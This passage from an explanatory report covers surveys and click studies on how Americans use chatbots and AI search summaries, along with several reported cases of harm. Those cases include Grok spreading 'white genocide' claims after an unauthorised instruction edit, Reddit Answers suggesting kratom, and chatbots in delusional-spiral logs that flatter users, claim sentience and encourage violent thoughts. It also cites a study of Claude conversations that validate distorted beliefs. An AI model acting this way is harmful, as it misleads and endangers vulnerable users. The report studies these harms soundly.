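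Chatbots can also influence forums. Many of the AI comments have since disappeared from Reddit, but a company that collected the discussions earlier could have used them as training data. The invented counsellor's advice would then be labelled as a human opinion that had changed someone's mind.

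## Surveys, click records and reported cases

Few people accepted Chen and colleagues' paid offer to discuss politics with an AI, but many already use chatbots for other things. Surveys and browsing records show how many people AI answers reach, and reported cases show some of what can go wrong. Apart from one experiment on clicks, these sources cannot show average effects, because people choose whether to ask a chatbot and what to ask it.

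### News, health, personal advice and voting

About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily, according to a survey of 5,119 people that the Pew Research Center ran in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, 13% to get news and 10% for emotional support or advice. One in five adults under 30 used them for emotional support or advice.

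More people (60%) said they read the AI summaries above search results. Search engines may therefore expose more people to AI-written answers than chatbots do, including people who never decided to use AI.

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). A quarter of adults used them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, where a wrong answer could delay treatment. Of the people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 48% somewhat helpful. The researchers do not report what the chatbots advised or whether people followed it.

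For elections, the figures depend heavily on the question. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the lowest. The highest comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), in which 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving up to 44% who did. In between are a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026 and a Change Research survey of registered voters, which caucusai describes in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

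| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2026 | They were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research, May 2026 | They were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | They had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | They used chatbots, however rarely, to inform themselves about politics | Up to 44% |

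These results are compatible. Pew asked about current use for one set of elections, while AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI and did not limit the question to chatbots. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how a bill becomes law could count in Verasight's figure but in none of the others.

Of the people in Pew's 8%, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That last group is about 3% of all adults (0.08 × 0.40). In the Verasight poll, 63% of adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

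### Use of and trust in search engines

Search engines remain the more usual starting point, at least for news. When Pew asked Americans where they turned first for information about a breaking news event, 28% named search engines and 1% named chatbots, according to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*

The most detailed comparison of use and trust is about health, but its data are from February 2024, which is old for research on chatbots. In *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, Mendel, Singh and colleagues surveyed 2,002 Americans and found that 96% had used search engines for health questions and 32% had used chatbots. They then questioned 281 people who had used both. Of these, 62% usually tried a search engine first and 14% a chatbot.

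The 281 people trusted chatbots and search engines about equally. They found search engines more useful, but thought chatbots less biased and less favourable to advertisers. That impression may leave people unprepared for a chatbot that promotes products, as in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The comparison leaves out anyone who distrusted chatbots too much to try one, so it probably overstates the public's trust in them.

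Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' trust in AI remains low even as they use it more. People can distrust AI in general and still act on a particular answer, especially if it sounds reasonable and they have no other advice at hand.

The gap in use between chatbots and search engines is narrowing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the number of ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search had reached a fifth of Google's search volume.

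### Why self-reports can mislead

People do not always know when they are using AI. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 10% were unsure whether they had read AI search summaries. Others may have read one and mistaken it for an extract from a website.

Small differences in wording can also change a survey's results. In August 2025, 2% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. That is 25% in total, but six months later only 13% said they used chatbots for news. The gap probably arose because people who rarely do something will tick "rarely" if a survey offers it, but answer no to a yes-or-no question. Use is unlikely to have halved while chatbots were becoming more popular.

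Pew's samples are among the best available, though only about 3% of the people it tried to recruit answer a given survey. Pew weights the answers to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but weighting cannot fully correct for differences Pew doesn't measure, such as interest in technology.

A more serious problem with questions about influence is that people can't report a change they didn't notice. In the book experiment, most people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported no bias. Asking users whether a chatbot has changed their mind would therefore miss much of its influence, and would also count people who credit the chatbot with a decision they had already made.

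### What people click

Browsing records don't depend on what people remember. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 these people made 91,121 visits to Google results pages. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

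This comparison doesn't show that the Overviews caused people to click less, because Google shows them for different kinds of search than the ones that appear without them. Someone who types the name of their bank will click through to its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg needs one number and might not have clicked even without an Overview. Chapekis and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they could not adjust for what people wanted from the search.

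They also ran the searches again on 10 and 11 April instead of saving the pages people had seen in March, so some pages that had shown an Overview in March may have lacked one in April, and vice versa. Random errors of this kind would make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap could be larger.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a later experiment on whether AI Overviews cause people to click fewer links. The 1,065 American participants installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked ordinary links 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. This is a reduction of 38%, though a later summary by Agarwal and Sen gives 39.8%. Overviews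 had no detectable effect on how people rated their search experience.

In the observational data, clicks were about 47% less common on pages with an Overview than on pages without one, so much of that gap was probably causal. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one study counted visits with a click and the other counted clicks. Google also showed Overviews more often in the later study, for about 42% of searches in the 2026 experiment compared with 18% in the 2025 records, although the participants and their searches differed.

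People who click on sources less often have fewer chances to check an answer. A user who never opens the cited Reddit thread cannot see that replies had corrected a comment or that it was a joke, like the advice to put glue on pizza. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

But people who don't open a source may still doubt the answer, and may search again or ask a friend. The Overview makes people less likely to check sources, but checking is uncommon without one too. People clicked no result on 85% of visits to pages without an Overview, so many were already relying on the titles and short extracts that Google displays.

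*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that Google's AI Overviews reduce visits from search to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. Some of the people who no longer click through presumably still read facts from Wikipedia, but in Google's wording and without the article's notes and sources.

### Clicks from ChatGPT

ChatGPT sends people to other websites even less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) analysed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it.

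The tasks explain some of this difference. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten an email has no source to check, and many of its answers involved no web search. The units also differ, because a ChatGPT session can include several questions while each Google query counts separately. The 5.4% measures how often ChatGPT leads people to other sites, so it doesn't show how often they ignore sources that would have helped them.

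Households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after they started using ChatGPT, then fell by about 39% of their earlier average within 20 to 30 weeks. Households chose when to start, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. To address this, Shi and colleagues looked at February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Those users' conventional searches did not detectably change overall, though they fell by 36% in households that had searched relatively little before. ChatGPT therefore seems to replace search for some people and add to it for others.

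### Three reported cases

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The replies were public, so there is no doubt it made them. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person or explain the motive, and outsiders have to rely largely on its account of the cause. Nobody measured whether the replies changed readers' opinions.

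Forum data played no known part in the Grok episode. If xAI's explanation is right, one edit to Grok's instructions changed its answers to many people within hours, regardless of what it had learned in training. A chatbot's political slant is therefore not good evidence of a slant in its training data. The episode also suggests that crude interference is easy to notice, since users complained almost at once, but a subtler instruction might have lasted much longer.

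The link to a forum is much clearer in a case that 404 Media reported in October 2025. Reddit Answers had suggested kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, to people looking for ways to manage pain without opioids. Its answer to another question, about heroin, quoted a commenter who said the drug had saved their life. Reddit responded by changing where such answers could appear.

In this case, the forum text demonstrably made its way into the answer. The report does not show that anyone took a drug because of the answers, but the answers fit a pattern from Goyal and colleagues' audit, where one person's experience can read as general advice.

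The most serious reports concern people whose delusions a chatbot reinforced. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's labels matched the researchers' almost as well as the researchers' labels matched one another.

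The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21%. About 16% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One person died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

The logs record what the chatbots wrote, and journalists had confirmed the events described for some participants, but this does not show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Some users might have developed them anyway, and people who are becoming ill may also start to use chatbots more. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging harms that included delusions and suicide, but these claims are not findings of fact.

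Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it is unclear whether the 80% figure for sycophancy is unusually high. Their 19 participants came forward because of harm, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. No evidence connects these cases to forum data.

### How often conversations distort beliefs or decisions

To estimate how often conversations are harmful, researchers need a sample that wasn't chosen for harm. *Who's In Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which could supply the data.

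To protect users' privacy, the study used AI models to review the conversations. A small version of Claude first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort the user's view of reality, moral judgments or actions. A "severe" rating for the user's view of reality meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information.

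In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the model also checked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to say that they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
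| Signs that the user's view of reality had been distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. They are also averages over all Claude conversations, including the roughly 40% about software. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% for software development. The 8% includes milder cases that the table's figures exclude, such as a user who regularly asks Claude what to do.

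Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice will not go back and tell the chatbot. Errors by the model could also make the figures too high. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would add 0.05 percentage points, about as much as the whole rate for distorted views of reality. The researchers report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

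The logs also don't show what would have happened without Claude. In the most common pattern, users sought confirmation of a distorted belief and built on Claude's replies. Some might have found the same confirmation through a search engine or on a forum. Claude validated existing beliefs or overstated the certainty of claims more often than it invented false information.

These distortions most often concerned what another person thought or felt. For example, a chatbot given only a tenant's account of a flatmate's unpaid rent might call the flatmate "clearly a narcissist". Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

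In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Conversations with this potential also received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trained a chatbot on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as OpenAI probably did with its withdrawn update to GPT-4o.
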